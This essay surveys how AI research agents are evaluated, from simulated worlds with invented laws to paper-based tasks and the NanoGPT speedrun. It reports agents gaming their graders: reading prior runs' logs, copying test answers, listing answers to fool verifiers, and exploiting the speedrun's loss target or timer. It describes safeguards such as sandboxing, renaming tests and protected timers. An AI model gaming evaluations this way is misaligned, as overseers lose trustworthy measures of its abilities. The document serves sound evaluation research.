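Later benchmarks require the agent to find more for itself. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulates moving bodies under altered laws of motion. The agent proposes several rounds of experiments, sees the raw trajectories, and submits both a written explanation and a program that implements the law. The best of eleven models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has fourteen basic scenes that each change one law and another with normal physics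 as a control, so an agent that always reports an altered law will be wrong at least once.

An agent may fail in an invented world because the world is badly designed. Lorup cites work showing that some DiscoverPhysics worlds require distinctions that the permitted experiments can't reveal. Some failures there are probably due to impossible tasks, so the pass rate may understate what the models can do. A badly designed world can also be too easy, so that an agent can solve it by habit. To guard against both faults, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) requires that an agent succeed if it knows the rules and fail on its first attempt if it knows nothing.

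Lorup tests this requirement numerically at each of 178 difficulty levels, using 64 trial worlds per level. A scripted ideal reasoner must solve at least 75% of them. The strongest plausible policy that skips the reasoning may solve at most 25%, and specific shortcuts, such as submitting the correct answer to a different world, at most 35%. Every message to the agent includes the complete scoring rule, so the agent can't fail by misunderstanding what counts as success.

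The same method can show which skill a world tests. Lorup ran every permitted experiment in a fixed order and had the ideal reasoner interpret the results. This solved 98% to 100% of the worlds that require telling mechanisms apart, where the hard part is the analysis, but only 2% to 28% of the worlds that require inferring a rule, where the agent has to choose its experiments well.

Even in a well-checked world, a score depends on how long the model is allowed to think. On 84 of the harder tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 when each response could use up to 16,384 tokens, and 57 at its highest effort setting with up to 393,216 tokens. The ideal reasoner solved 79. The largest remaining gap was in tasks with eight or more stages, where an early mistake can spoil later answers. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 of these 14 tasks, and the ideal reasoner solved 13.

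### ARIA's benchmark and the old logs

The British research funding agency ARIA used invented laws to test whether models can find rules unlike any they have seen. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), the agent, Albert, explores five simulated worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that contradict what the same experiments would show on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha withhold the details to keep them out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking the worlds.

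Albert's harness divides the work into roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director picks an experiment, and a Technician carries it out. When the records grow too long, a Chronicler summarises them. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Gemini and GPT models count the correct rules in the theory, and people check many of the results.

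GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest models tested, scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both have since been overtaken. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules there were not found by any model. So the models can infer at least some rules that contradict real science, but success in one field did not reliably predict success in another.

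Rowstron and Chadha's scoring is generous in two ways. It counts only the best of three runs in each world, so an agent that solves a world half the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once. It also deducts nothing for false rules. A theory with three true rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules, although the second would be much better science. Rowstron and Chadha plan to penalise false claims in later versions.

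In early runs, when old logs or shared working folders were visible, agents sometimes tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as moral cheating, because earlier logs are relevant evidence and the environment had left them accessible. But separate runs are then no longer independent, and a model might score well because an earlier model did the work. Inventing the rules only stops agents from using answers they learned in training. Agents on machine-learning research tasks have also exploited accessible files.

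Rowstron and Chadha responded by isolating each run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and restricting what the agent could remember. In a separate materials test, they allowed some memory between runs, using a filter that kept general advice, such as checking promising results again, but removed exact parameter values. They recommend that evaluators assume agents will look for shortcuts and keep an audit trail showing which experiment produced each observation. They do not report how often agents tried to read the logs or how much doing so raised their scores.

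The materials test also shows how a simulator can separate luck from real improvement. The agent adjusts 40 ingredients to make the best alloy and sees only noisy measurements, but the final score uses the alloy's true quality from the simulator. Experiments beyond the first 15 reduce the score. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. Neither code nor memory reliably improved the scores, and many of the more ambitious programs ran out of time.

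### Renaming the objects

An agent can also satisfy a grader with a "rule" that merely lists the answers. Suppose a model sees several trains and must explain which ones go east. A real rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The model could instead answer that train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. A grader that only compares the labels would accept either answer.

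*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) introduces isomorphic perturbation testing to distinguish a general rule from a list of named trains. The evaluator first checks whether the model's answer gives the right labels, then renames every object and checks again. Train 0 might become train X, but colours and shapes stay the same. A rule about red cars still works because the renamed train still has a red car, but a list that includes train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. The evaluator needs only the model's answer, so the test also works on commercial models whose internal reasoning is hidden.

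The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives results for 1,000 such puzzles. GPT-5 Nano at medium reasoning effort gave shortcut answers on 368 of them. None were among the 250 simplest puzzles and 184 were among the 250 hardest, so the model seems to have resorted to listing when it couldn't find a rule. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini found more genuine rules but also took more shortcuts. Its share of genuine correct rules rose from 55% at low effort to 80% at high effort, while its shortcut answers rose from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. Gemini 3 Flash reached 81% without any shortcuts, so a model can find a high share of correct rules without also taking shortcuts.

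These tests measure how well reasoning models infer rules from given examples. The models run no experiments, so the tests don't evaluate full research agents. A contrived rule that picks out each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and shapes would still work after renaming but fail on new trains, so evaluators also need fresh examples.

Renaming can also test interactive agents. Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief in a small grid world where an agent has to work out which key opens a door, then renamed every colour and room. The agent succeeded 70% of the time with the original names and 81% with the new ones, so it was evidently not relying on familiar labels.

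### From simulation to real research

Jansen and colleagues warn that success in DiscoveryWorld may not carry over to real discovery, where there are far more possible actions and explanations. A simulated instrument gives a reading in one step, whereas a real one may need calibration or break down, and its errors may not follow any simple pattern. Except for the causal world, ARIA's worlds with hidden laws are largely deterministic. Rowstron and Chadha also warn that worlds designed with the help of language models may suit the way language models reason.

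Lorup trained a model with 9 billion weights on simulated laboratory problems about replicating results. Its success on new worlds of the same kind rose from 22% to 72%, compared with 45% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under the same token limits. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the trained model scored 61%, while Flash, with a larger token allowance, scored 85%. The larger allowance explains some of the difference, but an agent can become very good at one kind of simulated problem without being the better analyst overall. Researchers would have to test the same agents on simulated and real problems to find out whether simulated scores predict real discoveries.

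Simulated worlds also nearly always contain an answer. Lorup removes any world whose hidden rule the permitted experiments can't identify, which makes the scoring fair. But real researchers often face that situation, and the right conclusion may be that the data can't settle the question or that there is no effect to find. Testing an agent only in solvable worlds doesn't show whether it would draw either conclusion when it should.

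## Tasks taken from published research

Real data contain noise, gaps and awkward file formats that simulated worlds mostly lack. Evaluators usually take such data from published papers, so that the grader can compare the agent's result with the published one. The main weakness is that the agent's model may have been trained on the paper.

### From a paper to a task

The evaluator chooses a result from a paper with public data, gives the agent the data and a goal but not the result, and grades the agent's code or claim. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 such tasks from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. In one task, the agent must train a model on ClinTox, a dataset of drugs, to predict whether each drug is toxic and whether regulators have approved it. The agent receives a short instruction, a description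 of the files and, in some runs, an expert's notes on topics such as how to represent a molecule numerically. It must write a complete Python program, which the evaluator runs.

The ClinTox task counts as solved if the predictions for the test drugs reach an ROC-AUC of at least 0.77. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In other tasks, sleep and waking times calculated from motion-sensor data must match reference values, and an LLM judge compares a map of Toronto's fire-station coverage with a reference map.

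Nine graduate students wrote the tasks by adapting code released with the papers. Nine subject experts then checked whether the tasks were realistic, and on their advice Chen and colleagues revised 41 instructions and dropped three tasks. In early trials, some agents copied the true answers from the test file instead of training a model, so Chen and colleagues replaced those answers with dummy values such as −1. Where possible, they also deleted five items from each test set. A program memorised from public code loads the original dataset, so its output doesn't match the shortened test set and it fails.

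With three attempts per task, the best agent in the main comparison solved 32.4% of the tasks, or 34.3% with the expert notes. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 42.2% at more than ten times the cost of the other models. Princeton's *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard lists a best score of 33.3%, but its newest models date from August 2025. Newer models do well on comparable work. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which gave agents one hour to repair or extend large scientific codebases, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% of 85 tasks.

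### Longer chains of steps

Most ScienceAgentBench tasks cover a small part of a project. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), Ai2's suite of 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems, also includes whole projects. Its tasks include rerunning experiments from machine-learning papers, reproducing published analyses, searching the literature, and taking a research idea through to code and a written report. Programs grade some answers, and LLM judges grade the rest against lists of criteria.

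Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents in 22 classes, where a class is one harness design that can run with different models. They gave the agents standard tools and recorded costs, because a better search engine or a larger budget can otherwise make an agent look better than it is. They found progress on some individual skills but concluded that AI was still far from solving research assistance.

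The hardest projects in AstaBench typically need 10 to 15 steps. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) notes that published agents completed up to about 70% of individual steps but almost never a whole project. Most of the difference arises because a project is complete only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.7, all ten succeed with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and all fifteen with probability 0.5%. To finish half of the ten-step projects, an agent would need to succeed at about 93% of the steps.

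Other benchmarks compare the agent's result with the best published one. In *NatureBench* (2026), which has 90 tasks from Nature and related journals, Claude Opus 4.7 beat the published result by a clear margin on 17.8% of tasks and at least matched it on fewer than half. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a physics benchmark on which no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. It also warns that almost all such controlled results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

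### A fly experiment from video to conclusion

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied one long analysis from fly optogenetics. Researchers in this field use light to switch selected neurons on or off in genetically modified flies and film how the flies' behaviour changes. Turning the videos into a conclusion involves seven stages, each of which can take a scientist from hours to months of programming.

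The agents developed their programs on 3 of 44 videos, or on 3 of 11 experimental conditions, and the evaluators ran the programs on the full set. To pass a stage, a program had to come close to the scientists' software, or match it for body tracking. When the evaluators graded each video separately, at least 95% of the videos had to meet the standard.

The table shows the number of passes for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, the two agents that attempted both the separate stages and the full analysis. Each agent had three runs per setting. In the full analysis, the agents received the instructions for all seven stages at once.

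| Stage | Passes as a separate task | Passes within the full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking each fly's body | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Aligning the coordinates | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Computing movement features | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6, after evaluators inserted correct tracking |
| Recognising walking | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Locating 21 points on the body | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Dividing leg movements into swing and stance | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6, after evaluators inserted correct tracking |
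| Testing for effects on walking | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

When the stages were set as separate tasks, the agents did best on those with labelled examples or exact definitions. Several of their programs for locating body points and recognising walking matched or beat the scientists' software on held-out data. Body tracking had no labels or score, so the agents had to judge their own output. In six of the eight tracking runs with more than one version, the agent submitted a version worse than its best, and in four it submitted one worse than its first.

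Scientists often check tracking by drawing the tracked positions on the video. The agents also looked at images, but misread or dismissed visible errors more often than they fixed them. For example, one agent saw that its cropped pictures of flies were crooked and blamed the flies' wings, when the cause was a bug in its rotation code.

Good averages on the held-out videos sometimes hid failures on individual videos. GPT-5.4 in a third harness, Terminus-2, met the standard for average performance at aligning coordinates in two of three runs, but in both it failed on more than 5% of the videos. The datasets were over 250 times larger than those in ScienceAgentBench, so the agents had to manage long computations. One agent stopped a training run after 11 minutes because it mistook the total processor time, 458 minutes, for elapsed time.

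Horstmann and colleagues investigated why the full analysis failed. When they replaced the agents' body tracking with correct tracking, the final stage still failed in all six runs. When they supplied correct inputs from every earlier stage, three of the six passed, so accumulated errors explain much of the failure. But the agents also did worse on stages graded independently of earlier output, such as locating body points. Nearly half of the model files they submitted for body points and walking broke the required format, although the format instructions were the same as in the separate tasks. The agents also chose simpler methods and trained some models for less time.

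The final stage also failed in all six runs that used a shorter prompt describing only the final goal. These results come from one laboratory's analysis and from models that newer ones have surpassed, but they still show that success on separate stages is a poor guide to success on the whole task.

### Recall, lookup and rediscovery

Contamination can occur through recall, where the model learned the published answer in training, or lookup, where the agent finds the paper or the answers during the run. Either can lead to the same report as rediscovery, where the agent works out the finding from the data. Partial recall is harder to notice. For example, a model that vaguely associates leaf photographs with misleading backgrounds will run the right experiment first.

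Evaluators can restrict what an agent looks up. AstaBench's literature search can exclude papers published after a set date, and ScienceAgentBench keeps the test answers out of the agent's files. Recall from training is harder to prevent, because evaluators can't reliably remove a paper from a trained model. *TruthInsightBench* hides the identity and conclusions of its source papers, which date from 2018 to 2024, but acknowledges that a model may have seen them in training. Recall evidently isn't enough to solve such tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best agents pass between a few percent and about 20% of tasks on benchmarks that hide the target paper and grade rediscovery.

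Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, directly measured whether models recall published formulas. They assembled 118 problems from 381 papers in six disciplines. Each problem asks for a formula that fits scientific data. Before showing the models any data, they described only the input and output variables and asked for the published formula five times. Three correct answers out of five counted as recall. All fourteen models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1% of the formulas.

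In the main task, the published formula is a baseline to beat. For problems graded by prediction error, the score is

score = 1 − ½ × (error of the agent's formula / error of the best published formula),

with negative values set to zero. Repeating the best published formula earns 0.5, and halving its error earns 0.75. GPT-6 had the highest average, 0.51.

Models beat the published formula on 36% of the problems that no model could recall, compared with 12% of those that every model could recall. Memory therefore can't explain most of the improvements. The difference between the two groups is harder to interpret, because famous formulas may already fit so well that there is little to improve. A formula that fits better can also be scientifically wrong. On a nuclear-physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

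Huang and colleagues also used a milder form of the invented laws found in simulated worlds. They added new terms to published formulas and let agents query a simulator based on the modified formulas. Recall helped the models recover the published form, which they did in 92% of the problems whose formula they all knew and 61% of those whose formula none knew. It did not help with the new terms, and the models recovered the complete formula in 12% to 13% of problems whether or not they knew the original. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the complete formulas overall and 39% where no model had recalled the published one, which is good evidence that its success did not depend on memory.

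### Results newer than the model

Evaluators can also use papers that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used this defence when testing whether a model can predict which of two research ideas will work better, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Both ideas are compared in the same paper, and the winner is the one that did better on more of that paper's benchmarks.

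Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict the winner of each pair. They tested it on 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the base model's cutoff. The system could search the literature, but only for papers from before the cutoff. A prediction counted only if the system chose the same winner when the two ideas appeared in reverse order. The system was right on 77% of the pairs, compared with about 52% without fine-tuning.

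For the human comparison, 25 experts judged 45 pairs from language-model research, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the human score to 27 pairs (60%). The system's lead over the majority vote is substantial, but its two-pair lead over the best experts could easily be luck.

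A cutoff prevents recall of the result but does not stop a model from using superficial clues. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, but this did not mislead the system. They also had a language model suggest other possible clues, such as how specialised an idea was, and kept 289 for testing. Accuracy averaged 81.3% where a clue favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser. The system may have relied partly on such clues, but it was usually right even when they favoured the loser.

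The strictest test used unpublished projects. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 ideas, about half from experts and half from an AI agent. After leaving out ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline. The system predicted 21 correctly, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

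The protection is also temporary, because papers from 2024 and 2025 may be in the training data of current models. Evaluators therefore have to keep collecting new results. Wen and colleagues' system also did not run any experiments. It succeeded at judging which ideas to try, which is only one part of research.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models predicted which of the compared ideas would do better at least as well as frontier models did, but it did not establish how much the predictions help in choosing ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how much such predictions help, using records of more than 2,600 AI experiments. Models predicted which changes would help, and research agents used the predictions to choose which changes to try. Predictions informed by earlier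 experiments in the same environment raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and those informed by other environments raised it by 11.6%.

### When the paper is a poor standard

Even a result that the model has never seen may be a bad answer key, because the paper may be wrong. In the fly study, agents kept failing to align the coordinates in certain videos. Horstmann and colleagues checked those videos and found that the scientists' reference had flipped the coordinates. They also found a bug in the reference code for angles, and errors in the definitions of some movement features. Those errors had survived several rounds of peer review. Without these checks, the evaluators would have marked correct programs as failures.

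A badly chosen threshold can cause the opposite error, letting poor solutions pass. Horstmann and colleagues point to a cell-counting task in ScienceAgentBench that allows an average error of 30 cells, although some images contain as few as nine.

Sometimes several analyses are defensible. The first instructions for the final fly test did not define what counts as one sample, so agents pooled the data in different ways, some of them valid. The instructions also did not mention that the scientists' reference program excluded some of the leg movements. Horstmann and colleagues defined the sample and removed the exclusion from the reference program. This made the grading fairer but took away a decision that a researcher would normally have to make. As an alternative, they suggest measuring how much two scientists' solutions differ and allowing the agent the same margin.

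Evaluators can instead grade how the agent reached its conclusion. Scripps AI Enablement describes a benchmark of 100 biomedical tasks, developed with the source papers' authors, that grades the run log on six criteria, including choice of method and statistical rigour.

TruthInsightBench goes further and largely abandons the answer key. Each of its 40 tasks uses data from a different published study. The builders first confirmed that the data alone were enough to derive at least two of the study's main results, then hid those results and gave the agent a neutral goal. The agent may report any claim it can support. An LLM judge gives each claim up to 100 points for its evidence, and the task score is

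0.6 × best claim + 0.2 × second-best claim + bonuses − penalties.

An agent earns at most 10 points for matching the hidden findings, so it can score well with a sound claim that the original study never made.

Four harnesses running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored between 58.4 and 60.3, with no reliable difference between them. Their claims earned 78% to 81% of the points for traceable evidence, but only 11% to 16% for control tests and 9% to 14% for robustness. In one chemistry task, the data contained spikes that looked like a new physical effect but could have come from the method used to interpolate between measurements. Comparing several interpolation methods would settle the question, but the agents rarely ran such tests. Each harness ran each task only once, and the model was mid-strength with its reasoning mode switched off, so stronger agents may do better.

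Without an answer key, the results depend much more on the judge, and TruthInsightBench has not yet compared its judge with human experts. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports a test in which LLM judges were less than 55% accurate and weakest at verifying evidence. Huang and colleagues' judges did better, agreeing with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Those judges answered narrower questions, such as whether a formula satisfies a stated physical constraint, and could run code to check. An LLM judge is probably more reliable on specific checks like these than when rating the overall quality of a claim.

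## Open-ended optimisation compared with human effort

For many research goals, nobody knows the best possible result, so evaluators have no published answer to grade against. For example, they can time a training program without knowing how fast such a program could be. Instead, they usually compare the agent's result with what people have achieved on the same goal, preferably with an estimate of how much effort that took.

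### Medals and time budgets

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. An agent receives the data and instructions and has 24 hours to submit predictions. The grader scores the predictions, compares the result with the competition's private leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules, under which bronze in a large competition means the top 10% of teams. OpenAI's o1-preview, in a harness built for Kaggle, won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each, it won at least one medal in 34.1%. The second figure benefits from luck because it counts the best of eight attempts, and only the grader's results show which attempt that was.

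Later agents did better. The system in *The FM Agent* (2025) beat the median human entry in 51.56% of the competitions, compared with 29.4% for o1-preview. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) cites a fairly small model, trained specially to improve programs, that scored 71.21% on an easier subset. Medals are a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) mainly uses the share of leaderboard entries that a submission beats, because one of its 17 competitions supplied more than half of the gold medals and twelve supplied none.

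A leaderboard also doesn't record how much work went into each entry. RE-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks at several time budgets. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents did better than the experts when time was short and worse when it was long. The survey found no later results for this test. Agents could also score well on RE-Bench without doing the intended research. In one task, the agent is meant to use small training runs to predict how well a model would perform with much more computation. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that made the prediction without training models of different sizes.

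### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible. Timing stops when the model's loss on a held-out sample of web text reaches 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips but may change the model's design, the training method or the low-level code. Each record builds on the code of the one before, and every change is published.

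In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, classified the first 77 records. Over nearly two years, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. Most of the gain came from changes that METR rated shallow or moderate. The best-known change rated deep is Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), which developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

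Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Hiverge improved how the chips share work, Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation, and Aster made memory access more efficient. *Aster* (2026) reports a 1.6% gain for Aster, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, and gains of 1.3% and 0.9% for the other two. The fourth agent, Station, changed the training schedule and found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but recent human records look much the same, and four cases are too few to show a difference.

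METR gives four reasons for caution about such evidence:

- **Contamination.** A model may have learned the relevant ideas from public code or papers.
- **Survivorship.** The history contains only successes. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computation they used or how closely people directed the agents.
- **Scale.** A trick that helps a model with 124 million weights may not help one with 100 billion.
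- **Composability.** Initial training is only one part of AI research, and it's unclear how much faster the whole would go if this part sped up.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed including cost in the comparison by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

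METR first estimated what people's progress costs. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together gained 9.8%, had taken about 142 hours, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A language model that estimated the effort behind each record arrived at 10 hours. METR raised that to about 16, because the model had underestimated the contributors' own figures. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. If G(B) is the agent's percentage gain after spending B dollars, the horizon is the budget that satisfies

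G(B) = B / 2,500.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. People would be expected to gain 1% for every $2,500 spent, or about 1.3% for $3,300, and the agent gained the same amount for that money. For $10,000, people would be expected to gain 4%, but the agent finished at about 1.5%.

METR explains the flattening by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and then runs out. A second run on the same code won't double the gain, because it mostly finds the same improvements. For the same reason, an agent will look worse if it starts from code that another agent has already optimised. An agent whose returns never fell behind people's would have no horizon. If that held across frontier AI research, the agent would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

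The estimate depends heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With cheaper human labour, even the ranking of the two models changes. METR considers the comparison between models more robust than the dollar amounts. That seems right for large differences between models, but not for this pair.

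The true human cost is probably above $2,500. One contributor estimated another 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year, which METR did not count. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records. METR also left out the work behind the papers that contributors borrowed from, and the contributors' computing costs. The computing costs were small, as the same person had spent only about $3,000 on all 18 records.

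### Six runs and a re-test

METR started six models from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and has an official time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including computation, and had 32 chips for its experiments. METR chose a late starting point so that the models would not know the records that followed, and none showed any knowledge of them when asked.

The agents could score their programs as often as they liked, and identical training runs differ slightly in speed and final loss, so some of the best scores were luck. METR therefore took every program reported as an improvement and reran it at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left them with horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 kept a gain of about 1%, equivalent to one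 or two typical human records. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest by then.

Noise can also mislead an agent while it works. Shi and colleagues examined 310 experiments from other speedrun runs for which the logs contained the real result. Only 16% of the experiments that the agents judged to be improvements had actually beaten the best result so far, and 60% of the follow-up experiments built on a false improvement. Retesting the final program corrects the score, but it can't recover the time the agent spent refining useless changes.

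### What the maintainer rejected

A speedup that holds up across 40 reruns may still not be useful. METR asked the contest's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the shared code, to review the ten main changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer judged seven good enough to merge. Those seven accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

One rejected change fixed occasional memory crashes without making training faster. The other two exploited the finish line:

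- Opus 4.8 let training run past its planned end and stopped as soon as the loss touched 3.28, which saved about 0.55%.
- GPT-5.5 stopped updating large parts of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved about 0.5%.

The maintainer called both changes brittle because they depend on the contest's exact target. Someone training a model for use wants a low loss and doesn't care when it first reaches 3.28. METR counts these changes as a special case of reward gaming. They are a less clear example than tampering with the timer, since the maintainer considered some of the underlying techniques, such as freezing parts of a network late in training, quite reasonable.

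The best accepted changes were real engineering. GPT-5.5 studied the step times in its own logs, found that data loading was slow, and rewrote it for a gain of about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 gave the last stage of training a larger share of the schedule, which removed about 60 steps and saved 0.6% to 0.8%. But much of the work was small adjustments to numerical settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models.

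METR's published horizons include the rejected speedups, while the human rate comes only from records that the maintainer accepted, so the comparison favours the agents in this respect. If we count only the mergeable share, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9% and GPT-5.5 about 0.5%. People would need roughly $2,250 and $1,250 of labour, respectively, to match those gains.

Other features of the study may have held the agents back. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the harness kept all 32 chips available throughout. METR expects that a more efficient harness would save money but not raise the maximum speedup much. Record 78 already contained some agents' optimisations, including Station's. METR also doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on the speedrun. If they had, the results would overstate how well the agents do on new problems. The Decoder's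 *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that the study left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The maintainer's review was possible because METR had already blocked cruder ways of stopping the clock. After seeing agents try to cheat in early versions, METR let them edit only one file. A protected program ran the timer, checked that the model started untrained, and calculated the loss from the model's raw predictions. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) took similar precautions in an earlier speedrun environment, where OpenAI's o3 cut the time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds after about 900 candidate programs. Their environment replaces any loss function the agent writes with its own. They acknowledge that this also rules out honest improvements to the loss calculation. Locus's record was such an improvement, so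 a safeguard this strict would probably have excluded one of the four gains credited to agents.

### Recovering past progress

Evaluators can also start an agent from an old record and measure how much of the later human progress it recovers. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from successive records. The agent starts with one record's code, and its score is

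fraction recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time).

If the next record cut the time from 300 to 240 seconds and the agent reached 276, the agent would have recovered 24 seconds of the 60-second improvement, or 40%.

In some runs, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents hints describing what the next record had changed. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46%, its best result, with pseudocode, a text summary and a short paper together. These agents therefore had trouble implementing a known idea as well as finding one. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

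Progress was harder to sustain when o3-mini had to build on its own code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third, even with every hint. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, covers a longer stretch of history. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, reports that agents on this benchmark get about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, without internet access, and recover less than 10% of five months of human progress. Prime Intellect has run larger experiments on another track of the speedrun. That track counts training steps instead of seconds and mainly allows changes to the optimiser and its settings.

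In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, both better than the human baseline of 2,990. But the agents could read the changes that people were proposing to the contest, and their best programs relied heavily on these changes. Opus 4.7 found one important component, a variant of Muon, only because a restart led it to download the latest proposals. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The agents were good at combining and tuning other people's methods, which is useful but doesn't amount to doing better research than those people.

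Prime Intellect's second experiment, in August 2026, removed internet access and compared 18 models in 153 runs. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap, while Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. So a stronger model could close most of the gap without seeing the latest proposals, though newer models have since replaced Fable 5. GPT-5.5's result worsened from 2,950 steps in the earlier experiment to 3,234, which fits the view that it had depended on people's ideas. However, the two results are not cleanly comparable, because its best run in August lasted about a day and had no human guidance.

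To claim a record in the August experiment, an agent had to train its program with eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the contest's target of 3.28. A program no better than the contest's target would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. Prime Intellect found that the models tended to have similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one bad run or a crash they had caused themselves. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, returned to failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and removed components that no longer helped.

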